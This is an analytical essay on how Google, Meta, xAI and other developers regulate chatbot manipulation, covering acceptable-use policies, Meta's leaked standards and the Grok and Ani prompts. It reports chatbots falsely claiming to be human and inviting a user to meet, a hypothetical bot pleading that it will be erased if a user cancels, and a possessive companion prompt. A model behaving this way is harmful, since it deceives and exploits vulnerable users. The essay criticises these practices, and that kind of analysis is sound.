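A rater can check a dose against a medical reference and can usually recognize instructions for building a weapon, but would find it much harder to say when a warning about dementia becomes manipulative. The supplement message might be acceptable with a less upsetting story, or with one more sentence about how common it is to forget names. A cautious developer might end up with a chatbot that avoids frightening subjects altogether and gives people with urgent symptoms a blander answer than they need.

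A list of forbidden outputs also has trouble with manipulation because the same text can be harmless or manipulative depending on who reads it and why. A novelist may want a sinister salesman's speech, and a charity may want an emotional appeal for donations. Google describes Gemini as a "steerable tool" and says it should write a letter arguing for lower taxes if a user asks for one. Banning fear or guilt in outputs would prohibit much of this work. A rule against using fear or guilt on the user would avoid that problem, but it would have to address the chatbot's relationship with the user, which Google's six categories mostly don't cover.

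The framework has a similar advantage because its tests produce numbers, which let Google DeepMind compare models' results with one another and with those of a group that never spoke to a chatbot. The comparison with flashcards is useful because a chatbot that persuades people no better than printed arguments adds little risk, even if it changes some minds.

The framework is less useful to outsiders than to the company, because they can't check whether a model is near a threshold when the framework doesn't name the high-stakes contexts or quantify severe harm. Google DeepMind says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), which covered the new level, reported that when a representative was asked how Google was limiting the danger, they replied that the company was tracking the ability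 and had developed new tests. Tracking and testing can show whether a model is dangerous, but the framework requires specific safeguards only once it is.

### Small harms to many people

A threshold for severe harm doesn't protect people from small-scale manipulation, and most manipulation by chatbots is likely to be small. The harm can still add up. If a million people each bought the $20 supplement every month, they would spend $240 million a year on something they didn't need. This loss would fall outside the framework's definition of misuse because no threat actor had planned it, though it might count if the supplement's maker had secretly arranged the messages.

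FAR.AI, a research organization, measures how often models attempt to persuade people of controversial, conspiratorial or harmful views. In August 2025 it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and several rival models did so almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports in its subtitle that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and Gemini had worsened. Attempting to persuade isn't the same as manipulating, and an attempt can fail, but a developer whose threshold covers only dangerous levels of success could miss a change like this.

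Google's best reply is that the framework was never meant to do this job. Google DeepMind states that the framework focuses on severe risks and complements the company's other safety practices, which address other risks under its AI principles. Omitting those other risks is therefore not a defect in the framework. Google can also point out that it tested Gemini 3 Pro in the everyday condition, reported an unfavorable result that it could have left out, and promised to look for remedies.

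That answers the charge that the framework is badly designed, but the other practices still have to cover the woman's case. The public ones are the six categories, which don't cover her message, and the general approach, which the message violates only by favoring one product. Google may well train Gemini not to frighten people into purchases, under internal instructions that it doesn't publish. If so, it could easily add a sentence to the guidelines, worded as a rule about how Gemini treats the user so that it wouldn't restrict novelists and charities. Google already counts manipulative cues in ordinary conversations, so it could also set a limit on them. It has published no such limit, and it released Gemini 3 Pro after the count had gone up.

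## Bind the user: acceptable-use bans on manipulating others

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids people from using Gemini to deceive others, but it doesn't cover what Gemini does to its users. Most large developers have a similar acceptable-use policy.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and identifies 127 distinct prohibited uses. Misinformation and harassment were the most common prohibitions, each explicitly banned by 26 developers, while 21 explicitly banned child sexual abuse material. Klyman suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

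Klyman also notes that a ban on a type of content generally applies only when a user's prompt requests that content.

### What seven developers forbid

Google last changed its policy in December 2024. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* comes with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Microsoft's code of conduct, dated April 2025, applies to businesses that use AI models through its cloud services. Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, has a similar Responsible AI Policy (2025). Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) covers the French developer's hosted products, including its chatbot, Le Chat. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, last updated its policy in November 2024. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, now publishes its terms as SpaceXSI (2026).

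| Developer | Words on deceiving or exploiting people | Whom the policy binds | Whom it protects | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "Frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" | Anyone using the Google services it covers | Not specified | A notice; repeated breaches may bring limits on the product or the whole Google account, with a right of appeal |
| Meta | "Intentionally deceive or mislead others" | Anyone using Llama 4, who must not let others break the rules either | "Others" | No penalty in the policy itself; Meta invites reports |
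| Microsoft | "exploit any of the vulnerabilities of a person" | Customers, users and the applications they build | Any person, including an application's own user | Loss of access, at Microsoft's discretion |
| AWS | "intentional disinformation or deception" | Customers, who must not let others do it either | Not specified | AWS may investigate and enforce |
| Mistral AI | "deliberately misleading, false, or intended to deceive others" | Users of its hosted products | "Others" | Suspension or termination, and a report to the authorities where appropriate |
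| Cohere | "exploit vulnerabilities such as age, socio-economic status, or disability" | Users, and businesses for the applications they build | Vulnerable people, including an application's own users | Restricted, suspended or terminated access |
| SpaceXSI | "Misleading others"; also "defrauding" and "scamming" | Consumers, developers and businesses | "Others" | Action against the account, up to termination |

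Of these texts, only Microsoft's and Cohere's use the word "manipulate" about people. Microsoft forbids subliminal techniques used "with the intent to manipulate or distort the behavior of a person" in a harmful way, and Cohere forbids attempts to manipulate public opinion on subjects such as health and politics. Google and SpaceXSI each use the word once, to forbid users from manipulating the company's own system. The word does not appear in the Meta, AWS and Mistral texts.

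### One message, two senders

Suppose Tom wants $2,000 for a holiday and asks a chatbot to write a message to his grandmother Vera, who is 81 and lives alone. The message falsely claims that he will be evicted on Friday, and adds that her late husband would never have let family down. She sends the money. Tom has broken all seven policies by using the model to deceive someone for gain. If the company finds out, it can usually suspend his account.

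Vera also pays $15 a month for a chatbot that runs on the same model, in the developer's own app. When she mentions that she is going to cancel, the chatbot falsely replies that the company will erase it on Friday if she leaves, and adds that her late husband would never have let a friend down. She keeps paying. Nobody asked the chatbot to write that message. Vera is the only user in the conversation, and she hasn't misled anyone. The company isn't a user of its own service, and the model isn't a party to the contract. So nobody has broken the acceptable-use policy, even though the message manipulates her in the same way as Tom's did.

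Meta, Mistral and SpaceXSI all protect "others", which in a contract with a user naturally means people other than that user. That includes Vera when Tom uses a chatbot to write to her, but not when she talks to a chatbot herself.

Mistral's ban on unqualified professional advice works the same way. Users without the proper qualifications must not rely on its products to offer medical diagnoses or health guidance to others. An unqualified man who uses Le Chat to diagnose his neighbor's rash breaks this rule, but he doesn't break it by asking about his own rash, because he isn't advising anyone else.

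The policies are also weaker on Tom's message than they first appear. Suppose he really is facing eviction, and the message says so but piles on guilt about his grandfather. The clauses on fraud and deception would no longer apply. A strict reader might call the message harassment, which several of the developers also ban, but one sorrowful letter probably wouldn't qualify. Cohere comes closest to forbidding it, because it bans "abusive practices" that exploit a person's age, but its examples are all commercial, such as exploitative lending and high-pressure sales. Microsoft bans exploiting someone's age only if this is likely to cause significant harm, so whether its ban applies might depend on how much of her savings Vera sent. Even for users, then, most of the seven developers ban deception but not truthful manipulation, so their policies cover less than the definition of manipulation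 proposed by El-Sayed and colleagues.

### Businesses that build chatbots on the model

Many people talk to chatbots that one company trained and another offers, such as a clinic's appointment-booking chatbot that runs on a rented model. The hard case is when the chatbot frightens patients with false warnings the clinic never asked for.

Microsoft and Cohere largely close that gap. Microsoft's bans apply to applications as well as to customers and users, so the chatbot's own behavior can put the clinic in breach. The clause on vulnerabilities covers "the objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behavior, so it can apply even if nobody planned the effect. Businesses must also test their applications continuously to find and correct undesirable behavior, and must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. Cohere requires a business to ensure that its application follows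 the same rules as every user, and asks customers to report violations in a model's outputs as well as those by people.

If Vera's chatbot came from a business that rented a Microsoft-hosted model, the false claim about being erased would arguably break Microsoft's ban on deceiving people. Without that claim, Microsoft's code would apply only if the chatbot's other appeals to guilt were likely to cause her significant harm, and paying an extra $15 a month probably doesn't qualify. Cohere's ban on abusive practices doesn't require significant harm, and its example of high-pressure sales tactics fits a chatbot that pleads with a customer not to cancel.

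Microsoft's earlier rules were broader in one respect. Its 2024 code for OpenAI models on its cloud prohibited "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect" of distorting a person's behavior. The 2025 code replaced that wording with a ban on deception and on subliminal techniques used with the intent to manipulate. It also dropped the ban on companionship chatbots, so businesses could now offer them as long as they weren't erotic or romantic.

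Meta's Llama 4 policy is milder. It requires a business to disclose "any known dangers of your AI system" to the people who use it. A business that knew its chatbot pressured customers into staying would have to warn them, but the policy doesn't require it to stop the pressure. A business that never looked for the problem would have nothing to disclose.

None of this applies when the company that trained the model also runs the chatbot, as Google does with Gemini and xAI with Grok. The gap matters less for Cohere, since it sells mainly to other businesses. A separate document, Microsoft's *Policies*, partly covers Microsoft's own products by applying its rules for consumer services to content "created by users or by generative AI applications". Microsoft's rules on prohibited content therefore apply to its own chatbot too, so the protection depends on what those rules prohibit.

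### Finding out about a breach

To enforce a ban, a developer has to detect violations. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse, including attempts to use generated content in scams. These methods have a fair chance of catching Tom if he explains his plan in the prompt. If he asks only for a touching letter about an eviction, nothing in the conversation shows that he made the eviction up. Vera could report him, but she has no reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote the letter.

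Outsiders know little about how often developers act on breaches. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's research center for large, general-purpose AI models (CRFM), reported that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when enforcing them. The figures come from CRFM's 2023 transparency index, so some of the companies may disclose more today, as Google does.

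A company also has to monitor its users' conversations to catch misuse, and Klyman warns that this could lead to breaches of privacy if the company protects the data poorly. The same monitoring could help with Vera's chatbot, however, because software that looks for signs that a user is planning a scam could also look for signs that the chatbot is exploiting the user. Vera's conversation contains all the evidence, including her plan to cancel and the chatbot's reply, so an unprompted message may be easier to detect than Tom's letter.

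### The argument for leaving it there

A developer could defend a policy that binds only people on three grounds:

1. A model is a tool without intentions, so only the person using it can manipulate anyone.
2. Whoever puts the model to use chooses its purpose and audience, and is therefore responsible for the result.
3. A developer that has released an open-weight model can no longer control what the model does, so it can only set terms for the people who use it.

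The claim about tools fits Tom's case. He knew the eviction was false, he chose his grandmother as the target, and he would have been just as much to blame if he had copied the letter from a book. Mistral AI takes a related view in its first principle, "Be neutral", that technology should be as neutral as possible. It's also reasonable to worry that a developer that took responsibility for every use would monitor users and refuse requests far more.

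But unlike a book, the model composes a new message in response to Vera's plan to cancel, and its developer trained the habits that shape the reply. Klyman points out that developers filter training data and train models to refuse requests that would break their acceptable-use policies. For example, OpenAI removed some erotic content from the data for GPT-4, and Meta's training of Llama 2 targeted risks that matched the bans in its license. AWS's *Responsible use* says that Amazon also aims to align its Nova models with its acceptable-use policy. A company that can train a model to refuse to write a scam letter can also try to train it not to pressure its own user.

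Developers also measure manipulative habits that their models show without a user asking for them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes testing its models for a propensity to deceive and flatter, and instructing them not to mislead the user. Google likewise counted Gemini 3 Pro's manipulative cues when it had told the model only to help. A developer can reply, probably truthfully, that it didn't intend these habits and that nobody at the company wanted Vera to feel guilty. But the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues doesn't require intention, and people commonly hold manufacturers responsible for unintended defects, especially ones the manufacturers have already measured.

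The argument for holding whoever uses the model responsible is strongest for businesses. A clinic that uses a chatbot, for example, writes its instructions, knows whether its patients are children or adults, and earns money from the bookings, while the company that trained the model may know none of this. Klyman also expects acceptable-use policies to influence corporate customers, because they are wary of legal risk.

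Amazon and Meta assign responsibility very widely on this basis. The AWS policy makes "You and your end users" responsible for all "advice given" and "actions taken" through use of its AI services. If Vera's chatbot ran on one of these services, that wording would make her partly responsible for advice it gave her. Meta now sells access to Muse Spark, a newer model that it introduced in April 2026 (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*). According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, Meta extended its customers' responsibility in August 2026 from the model's outputs to "any actions caused by the Outputs".

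When applied to the developer's own app, though, the claim counts against the developer. Google chose Gemini's purpose, wrote its instructions and offered it to the public, so Google is the one putting the model to use. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users that the chatbot's responses "should not be attributed to Google". That is a sensible warning against treating every answer as the company's official opinion. It is a less convincing reason for Google not to answer for how the chatbot treats people, because then nobody would be responsible for a manipulative message that the user didn't ask for.

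Ordinary users are also poorly placed to take responsibility. For example, Klyman suggests it may be reasonable to hold someone responsible for generating self-harm material to spread online, but not a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help. The same applies to Vera, who would have to recognize that the chatbot was exploiting her grief before she could do anything about it.

If a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer can't see the conversation or suspend an account. Mistral excludes its open-source models, and products that customers run on their own systems, from its usage policy. The policy does apply to audio models that customers run themselves, and Mistral's terms forbid using those for fraud or deception. Even where a license restricts use, courts may not enforce it. Klyman notes that these are copyright licenses, and that it's unclear whether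 copyright protects a model at all. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released the model under Apache 2.0, a general software license that Klyman lists among those that don't restrict use.

Despite these limits, developers are still responsible for setting rules for the chatbots they host. Google runs Gemini on its own computers and can change its instructions at any time. For open-weight models, the limits arguably make training more important. A contract is hard to enforce once somebody has downloaded the model, but the behavior the developer trained into it remains. Somebody who wants a manipulative chatbot can train that behavior away, and Klyman cites research in which further training removed a model's safeguards. That takes deliberate effort, though, and most people who download a model don't want to make it manipulative. A clinic that installs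 one unchanged would get whatever behavior the developer left in place.

The best defense of these policies is that rules on the chatbot's own behavior may belong in another document. OpenAI and Anthropic publish both kinds of document. A developer whose user terms omit the chatbot's conduct may still cover it elsewhere, as xAI does with its instruction not to mislead users and Meta did in its leaked internal standards.

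## Allow what users enjoy: Meta's leaked standards for chatbot conduct

Meta offers an assistant, Meta AI, and thousands of chatbot characters on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published two articles about Meta's internal rules for them, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document is a set of guidelines for raters and covers what the chatbot itself may do, unlike Meta's terms for users. It permitted much that other developers forbid, including romantic talk, and had no rule against a chatbot claiming to be human. Horwitz and a colleague later won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Meta, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* credits them with exposing "scams and AI manipulation".

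### How the rulebook worked

The document ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which reprints the Reuters article on the standards. Staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot behavior to accept when building and training Meta's AI products.

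The leaked standards relied largely on examples, pairing sample prompts with replies marked acceptable or unacceptable. If a user asked for a picture of the singer Taylor Swift completely naked, the chatbot had to refuse. If the user asked for her topless and covering herself with her hands, it could respond instead with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. For the prompt "kids fighting", an image of a boy punching a girl was acceptable, but a realistic image of one small girl impaling another was not. Raters could judge a reply to a new prompt by comparing it with the nearest example.

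The standards marked the outer limit of what the chatbot was allowed to do, and Meta wrote that they did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" replies. A developer still needs some way to choose among the permitted replies, and DeepMind's Sparrow used people's preferences for this. Current and former Meta employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected an emphasis on boosting engagement. If a company trains its chatbot towards replies that keep people talking, and the limits allow flirting, the chatbot may well learn to flirt without a rule requiring it.

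### What a chatbot could do

The standards prohibited chatbots from encouraging users to break the law and from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice in words such as "I recommend". They also prohibited hate speech, but an exception let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta's chatbots could, however, give false medical information. In Meta's own example, a chatbot tells someone that advanced colon cancer is usually treated by poking the stomach with healing crystals. The standards called this obviously incorrect but allowed it because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The ban on "I recommend" doesn't cover this example, since the chatbot only describes crystals as the usual treatment. By contrast, a chatbot could write an article falsely alleging that a living British royal had a sexually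 transmitted infection only if it added that the claim was untrue. The cancer patient would get only the general notice at the start of a chat that information might be inaccurate.

Meta could fairly reply that a chatbot would constantly break a rule requiring accuracy, because language models make mistakes and raters can't check every statement. That is a reason to tolerate errors nobody notices, but a much weaker reason to accept an answer that the rule-writers recognized as false. Google's ban on harmful factual inaccuracies shows that a developer can prohibit the dangerous cases without promising to be right about everything.

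The standards also allowed romantic role-play with adults and, until Reuters asked about it, "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's AI products were open to users aged 13 and over. The standards included sample replies for romantic role-play with a minor, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that Meta placed no restriction on chatbots telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet them. This did not instruct chatbots to lie, but the Sparrow study found that language models readily make such claims. A Meta rater who saw a chatbot do so would have had no rule to mark it against.

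### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently become confused. He began chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta itself had created. Horwitz, who read the transcript, reports that Wongbandue never asked for romantic role-play. The chatbot declared feelings for him, suggested meeting in person and, when he repeatedly asked whether it was real, assured him that it was. It then gave him an address in New York and a door code. In March 2025, while hurrying to catch a train there, he fell and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

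The transcript is only about a thousand words long. A notice at the top said that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the character's name, and a blue check mark, Meta's sign that a profile is authentic, appeared next to its picture.

The chatbot's assurance that it was real meets all three of the conditions that El-Sayed and colleagues set for manipulation. It influenced what he did, misrepresented a fact, and made him less able to judge whether the journey made sense. In the conversation, the chatbot also broke all four of Sparrow's rules on self-anthropomorphism.

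A rule against claiming to be human would handle this case better than a rule about outcomes, because it would have covered the chatbot's reply itself. The immediate cause of death was a fall on the way to a station, and nothing in the messages would have looked dangerous to someone checking for medical misinformation or incitement to violence. In *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025), Stanford legal scholar Robert Mahari notes that the harm from companion chatbots often comes from what users go on to do, so the causal chain is complex and legal liability is hard to establish.

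Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tried Big sis Billie and other Meta characters. They routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly rebuffed them, and they often suggested meeting and insisted that they were real. The test doesn't show how common this behavior was among Meta's chatbots, but it makes a single malfunction an unlikely explanation for the earlier conversation.

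### What Meta removed and what it kept

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the passages on children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that Meta had removed them, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Stone also acknowledged that the company had been inconsistent in enforcing its ban on such conversations with minors.

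Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports a different defense from a Meta representative, who described the offending passages as hypotheticals and not actual policy. That distinction is difficult to maintain for rater guidelines, because raters learn the policy from the hypothetical examples. An honest mistake is more believable, since reviewers can miss a few bad examples in 200 pages. But several departments had approved the document, and a letter from Senator Markey's office objected that Meta had revised it only after Reuters made it public.

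Meta did not change the provisions that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults. It declined to comment on Wongbandue's death, to explain why its chatbots could claim to be real or start romantic conversations, or to release the revised standards. Senator Josh Hawley demanded the rulebook and the manuals for enforcing it, and Meta missed the first deadline before it began handing over documents, according to Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation*.

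The secrecy matters because outsiders could learn things from such a document that a published content policy usually leaves out. Willison (2025) called rulebooks of this kind some of the best documentation of how an AI system can be expected to behave, and wished that AI companies were more open about them. A company has reasons to keep raters' examples private, including that they might help people find loopholes. It could still publish its general rules, such as whether a chatbot may claim to be human.

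### The pressure for less cautious chatbots

Two people familiar with the meetings told Horwitz that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, scolded managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this account.

In January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on its platforms, filed internal company emails and messages in court. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes a summary of a February 2024 meeting, according to which Zuckerberg wanted the company to present its approach as one of "choice and non-censorship". According to the summary, he also wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and racier conversation for adults on topics like sex.

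In another exchange, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, who then ran global policy at Meta, worried in an email that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

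The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, only other employees' records of his views. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking documents, and pointed out that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have sexually explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create romantic characters under 18. This fairly corrects the idea that Zuckerberg wanted no limits, but it does not affect the documents' account of the rules for adults, which fits the standards that Reuters had seen.

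### New rules for teenagers

Within weeks of the Reuters articles, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance. In September 2025 Business Insider obtained newer guidelines for the contractors who train the chatbots. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reported that these guidelines barred romantic role-play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. They also prohibited advice to minors about romantic physical contact, even holding hands. Chatbots could give information about abuse but could not describe it in a way that enabled or encouraged it.

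According to TechBriefly, the guidelines made an exception for romance in fiction. A chatbot could write a non-sexual love story for a minor, in the style of *Romeo and Juliet*, as long as neither the user nor the AI was a character in it.

This rule, which applied to minors, makes a sensible distinction. A love story is about other people, but in role-play the chatbot directs its affection at the user, who may come to believe in it. The rule preserves most of the value of fiction while limiting the chatbot's relationship with the user.

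On 23 January 2026 Meta went further and announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps worldwide. Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026) quotes the company as saying the suspension would last until an updated version with parental controls was ready. Diallo's *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (2026) reported that the new characters would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general were investigating Meta and other companies, and Meta's lawyers were trying to keep testimony about chatbots out of the New Mexico trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026).

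The suspension covered the characters, and Meta dealt with its general assistant through parental supervision. In July 2026 it said it would alert parents if a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can now see which topics their child has asked about in the app over the past seven days, though not the conversations, and can switch from the default setting for ages 13 and up to a more restrictive one (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). The list might show a parent that a child has been talking about relationships, but not that the chatbot had claimed to be in one.

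All these rules depend on Meta knowing who is a minor. In August 2026 it settled a suit by the attorneys general of 29 states over its social media's harm to children. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, lists the required changes, which include a stronger age-verification system and a two-hour daily limit for minors on Facebook and Instagram. Better age checks would make the chatbot rules for teenagers easier to enforce, but they would not have protected Wongbandue, who was an adult.

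### The argument from adult choice

Suppose Ana, a recently divorced 45-year-old, asks a chatbot to play a flirtatious sea captain. She knows it is software, enjoys half an hour of banter in the evening and goes to bed. Nobody has bypassed her reasoning or exploited a weakness. She could reasonably ask why a company that lets her read romance novels on its platform should forbid her to take part in one. A principle of choice lets her judge her own entertainment and keeps a very large company from policing adults' private fantasies.

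Companionship can matter more than entertainment. Zuckerberg has argued that most people have fewer friends than they want, and that digital companions will probably add to their social lives instead of replacing real relationships. Some critics of Meta partly agree. Livia Garofalo, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that conversations with chatbots comfort many people, and Mahari opposed banning companions outright because they can have value. Linda Wongbandue, Thongbue's widow, told Horwitz that she could see a case for an AI that guided someone out of a slump, but not for the flirting.

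In Meta's defense, it did label its chatbots as AI. Mahari thinks most users of AI companions probably don't believe the companions are human, but doubts that a one-line disclaimer will protect those who do.

The argument is strong for Ana because she asked for the captain and knows what he is. Wongbandue had not asked for a romance, and when he tried to find out whom he was talking to, the chatbot gave a false answer, so he could not make an informed choice. Respect for adult choice therefore supports letting chatbots play romantic characters on request, but counts against letting them start a romance unprompted or lie to someone who sincerely asks whether they are real.

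An exception for fiction that the user requests would still allow Ana's game. To protect someone like Wongbandue, the chatbot would also have to drop the character when the user seemed really to want to know whether it was human, and it could never propose a meeting as if it could attend. Raters would sometimes misjudge whether a user really wanted to know, since Ana might ask the captain whether he is real as part of the story. But wrongly staying in character is much worse than wrongly dropping it, because dropping it would only interrupt Ana's game for a moment, while a false answer sent Wongbandue to the station.

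The word "non-censorship" also fits chatbots less well than it fits social media. On Facebook it means letting users publish what they want to say. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford, told Reuters that producing troubling material is morally and technically different from letting a user post it, though the legal answer was still unsettled in 2025. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that by October 2026 legal experts were arguing that Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from suits over what their users post, does not cover content that an AI model creates. Ana's request for a sea captain is her own speech, so refusing it might fairly be called censorship, but stopping Big sis Billie from claiming to be a woman in New York does not censor any user.

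Even Ana's choice may become less free over time. Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another of the nine specialists, points out that aging or a personal crisis can make someone newly vulnerable. If Ana loses her job and starts talking to the captain for five hours a night, each reply may still be one she asked for and a rater would accept. Mahari suggests monitoring how long people spend with a companion and stepping in when they pass a certain limit, which would require a company to act against its interest in keeping them there.

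## Seek truth and publish the prompt: xAI's Grok instructions

Meta's rules for its chatbots leaked, but xAI has published some of Grok's system prompts since May 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In them, xAI tells Grok to seek the truth, be wary of the media and refuse to help with a short list of crimes. xAI did not publish the prompts it wrote for a set of Grok characters, including a jealous girlfriend, but outsiders obtained them in July and August 2025.

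### Two unauthorized changes

In February 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 3, users of Musk's social network X found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI let users see the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI engineer, said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, Musk was not involved, and "the system is working as it should". Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

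In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in replies to X users who had not raised the subject. xAI blamed another unauthorized change and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on, according to a Verge report reprinted in techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, explains more broadly that xAI publishes the prompts so people can see the explicit instructions Grok receives.

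Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that, of the developers it compared in November 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading chatbots. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers did not. At that time, xAI had published prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and two features of X, as well as the text it adds when businesses pay to use its models.

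### What xAI asks of Grok

The May 2025 prompts described Grok as "extremely skeptical". In July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had added an instruction to assume that some information from the media is biased. Users complained that Grok had moved to the right. In one reply, Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

The company soon faced the opposite problem, a chatbot that relied too heavily on one source. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion, it often searched for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for its maker's opinions to agree with. The company added a line requiring Grok's answers to come from independent analysis and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (Willison, 2025, *xAI*).

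A GitHub user, pre63, posted a copy of a Grok 4 prompt that opens with safety instructions, which override everything else. These instructions list 12 activities that Grok must not help with, including child sexual exploitation, violent crime, hacking, illegal drugs and weapons of mass destruction. Grok must not enforce any other content policies. It should treat users as adults, avoid lecturing them, answer factual questions truthfully, and not "deceive or deliberately mislead the user".

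This copy of the prompt doesn't forbid Grok to manipulate or flatter the user, or to encourage the user's attachment. The closest item on its list of crimes is social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or money. Like the acceptable-use policies, that rule protects the people a user might target rather than the user. The copy lacks the line about independent analysis, so it doesn't represent every version of the prompt.

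*Grok 4.2*, an outsider's summary of a later prompt, includes one instruction that discourages flattery. When a user corrects Grok and Grok is confident of the facts, it should push back while admitting that it could be wrong. The summary contains nothing about manipulation or attachment either, though it may have left something out.

### Published and live prompts

Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if it matches the one in use. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI's explanation quoted a line from the prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reports that he could not find that line in the history of the published files. xAI was updating the files by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates.

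As of September 2026, xAI had not changed the Grok prompts on GitHub since 18 November 2025, although it had released at least three new models in that time. It was still updating other projects on the site, where it uses the name SpaceXAI. In spring 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the prompts for its chat products. In July 2026, however, xAI released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the main system prompt.

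Even an up-to-date prompt file would show only some of what shapes a chatbot's answers. Grok 4 consulted Musk's opinions although nobody at xAI had written an instruction to do so. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that xAI called the habit wrong for "a truth-seeking AI" and said it was working on a fix to the model itself. People who read the prompt could not have predicted that habit, nor could they predict a manipulative one that Grok had picked up in training.

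### The girlfriend and the conspiracist

In July 2025, xAI introduced Ani, an animated companion in the Grok app. *xAI Ani System Prompt*, a copy of its instructions, describes Ani as a 22-year-old from a small town who is the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a committed, codependent relationship. Ani must be extremely jealous and possessive, shout expletives when jealous, and expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". The instructions also tell the model to "be human", to start most of the sexual talk, and to avoid asking whether the user is comfortable with a subject.

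Ani's instructions require everything that Sparrow's four rules on self-anthropomorphism forbade. They also require jealousy, which Suleyman wanted to keep out of AI. xAI went further than Meta, whose leaked standards allowed a chatbot to be romantic, by instructing Ani to be possessive.

If a user named Leo tells Ani that he is going to a colleague's birthday dinner, the instructions call for an outburst. Leo may find it funny, but he may also learn that it is easier not to mention his friends, or to stay at home. A human partner who treated him that way would be using his affection to control him. The instructions make no exception for users who seem isolated or distressed.

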